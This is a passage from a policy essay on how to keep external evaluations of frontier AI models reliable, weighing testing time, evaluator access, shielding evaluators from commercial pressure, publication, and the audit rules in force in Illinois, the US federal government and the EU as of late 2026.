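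Evaluators who take no money from the companies they test would gain little from a fund, because they still depend on those companies for access. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority that could order a company to provide the information an evaluator needs. Evaluators would then have less reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### Guaranteed testing time

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* argues that tests of one to three weeks often find only obvious problems. In that time, evaluators have to rely on public benchmarks and existing tools, and usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. With more time, they can build tests for the particular model, fix faults and repeat runs to get more reliable results.

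The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The argument for longer tests is convincing, though it rests more on evaluators' experience than on experiments. UK AISI's results with larger token budgets also support it, at least for cybersecurity. A direct experiment would give similar teams the same model for different lengths of time and compare what they found.

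The table compares the value of extra time with the value of shielding, using the earlier formula for a test that finds nothing. It keeps the same daily success rates (20% for a dangerous model, 2% for a safe one) and even starting odds, but assumes that evaluators who know about a launch dismiss half of the successes as unimportant. It shows the real chance that a model is above the capability threshold when evaluators report no successes.

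| Testing time | Evaluators count every success | Evaluators dismiss half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 27% | 38% |
| 20 days | 2% | 13% |

In this example, extra time matters more than shielding, since the lenient team with 20 days leaves less risk than the fair team with five. But the lenient team would believe the risk was 2% when it was 13%. A long test that finds nothing is very reassuring, so an undetected bias in it is especially misleading. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how many successes real evaluators dismiss.

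Longer tests can delay a release and take up the time of company staff who support the evaluators. The company may also change the model during those 20 days and release a different version from the one the evaluators tested. To address this, it could freeze the model during testing or repeat the most important tests on the final version.

More time also can't make up for poor access. Evaluators who can't switch off a model's refusals may simply collect 20 days of them. *Expanding External Access* proposes three levels of access:

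- For a minor update, evaluators might only put questions to the model and read its answers.
- For a large jump in capability, they could also train the model on their own data and see some of its internal workings.
- For the most consequential decisions, they would have full access to those workings.

Research by Che and colleagues, which the proposal cites, found that access to a model's internal state produced more robust results than questions alone. Shielding evaluators from release dates and commercial stakes does not give them that access.

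### What outsiders can check

Publication doesn't give evaluators more time or better access, but people may be more careful if they expect someone to check their work. Duflo and colleagues found tentative signs of this among auditors in Gujarat. Those who had recently had a reading rechecked reported more accurately at factories still under the old system, where they hadn't previously expected rechecks.

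Publication can have this effect only if readers have enough information to find a mistake. In the earlier biology example, the unshielded team reported "below" for a count that the written rule would have classed as "cannot rule out". If the company had adopted the rule and published it with the count, any reader could have seen that the verdict was wrong. If it had also published a dissenting evaluator's view that the model was probably above the capability threshold, readers would have known that the decision was close.

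But they couldn't have known that a one-sided recheck had lowered the count. They also couldn't have judged whether the rejected answers were unhelpful without reading them, and a company can't safely publish answers that might help someone recover a virus. Publication is therefore least useful for the tests that leave graders the most discretion. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian AI Safety Institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but to withhold hazardous datasets and techniques for getting past safeguards.

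*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. It proposes that independent auditors examine the confidential evidence. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version.

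Kalkar and colleagues would also require a public statement of what the evaluators tested, what they concluded, and the limits of that conclusion. Reports would separate the results of planned tests from anything the evaluators found by exploring. Unresolved disputes with the company would stay on record. An evaluator could conclude that there wasn't enough evidence, so a company couldn't get a favourable verdict by withholding access.

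If companies published their decision rules, outsiders could check whether scores cluster just on the safe side of the line, as the pollution readings did. But they would need many results. Across all pollutants in Gujarat, about 37% of auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 10% of the rechecks. If a company published five evaluations, the chance that at least three scores fell just below the line would be under 1% at the rechecks' rate and about 27% at the auditors' rate, so outsiders would usually miss the pattern. AI models also improve from one version to the next, so some honestly reported scores will fall just below the line before a model crosses it.

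Shielding would still be useful, because a published score can already contain the grader's bias. Publication can even create expectations, since the next evaluators can read the previous model's verdict. This isn't a reason to stop publishing, but it makes blind scoring more valuable. A company could also publish what its evaluators knew about the launch when they recorded their judgment, which would take almost no effort and reveal nothing hazardous.

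### The rules in December 2026

Illinois is the only American state that requires independent audits of frontier AI companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law covers developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, send the report to the state and publish a redacted copy. Failing to do so carries a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The larger penalty is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

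Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But the company still chooses its auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Frontier AI audits will attract far more public attention than audits of textile plants, which may keep auditors more honest. Even so, the Gujarat results are a good reason to assign auditors at random and recheck their work.

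The Illinois audits are also limited to checking whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, as *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains. They won't directly test whether a model is dangerous. A company could pass even if its evaluators had become too lenient, as long as it followed its published procedure. New York had passed a similar audit requirement but removed it after months of negotiations.

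The law gives auditors more information instead of restricting it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. Those materials will sometimes include release dates. Companies must publish a safety report no later than the release of a new model, and an auditor can't check that they did without knowing the release date. The date therefore matters for this audit, though not for judging a model's capabilities.

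The audits could still support shielding indirectly. If a company wrote a shielding procedure into its safety framework, the auditor would have to check whether the company had followed it. Legislators wouldn't need to work out the details of shielding, but companies would have to commit to it voluntarily.

At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January. Stan (2026) notes in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The commitments also don't stop the companies from choosing their own auditors. Kalkar and colleagues worry that this kind of self-regulation will devalue independent verification.

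Other American measures mostly concern who may act as an evaluator. California will let organisations apply for official status as independent verifiers, but doesn't require AI companies to use them. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five such organisations. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months by federally licensed evaluators.

The EU's Code does more to improve testing conditions. Besides the 20 business days, it calls for "appropriate" access without defining what that means in practice. Under the Code, companies whose models could pose systemic risks also need to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

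None of these measures is known to limit what evaluators may learn about a launch. Those that deal with information are meant to give evaluators more of it. This is compatible with shielding if the evaluating organisation receives everything and its own information manager decides who sees what. Kalkar and colleagues come closest to the forensic approach. They want evaluation bodies to treat bias as a foreseeable problem, and suggest a form of blind quality control.

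### Which remedy treats which cause

The remedies differ a lot in how much money and time they take. A common fund might take tens of millions of dollars from each large company and would need new institutions. Extending a test from one week to four could delay a launch by three weeks. Written decision rules and blind scoring take much less of both, so a company can adopt them whatever else it does. But if its evaluators have only three days and can't switch off the model's refusals, longer tests and better access will probably prevent more false clearances than shielding the evaluators will.

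Publication can expose all of the causes in the table, though it doesn't remove any of them, if companies disclose how long evaluators had for testing, who paid them, what they knew and what access they received.

| Cause of error | Remedy that treats it | Evidence for the remedy | What shielding would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | A guaranteed testing period | Good in cybersecurity, where more effort often raises scores | It may keep evaluators from stopping early, but gives them no extra days |
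| Payment | Random assignment and a common fund, with rechecks | Strong for pollution audits, untested for AI | It can hide what the company hopes for, but not who pays |
| Expectation | Shielding | Good evidence that expectations sway experts, weaker evidence that shielding improves final verdicts | It is the main remedy |
| Poor access | A right to deeper access | Some technical studies and evaluators' experience | Nothing, and careless filtering would make access worse |
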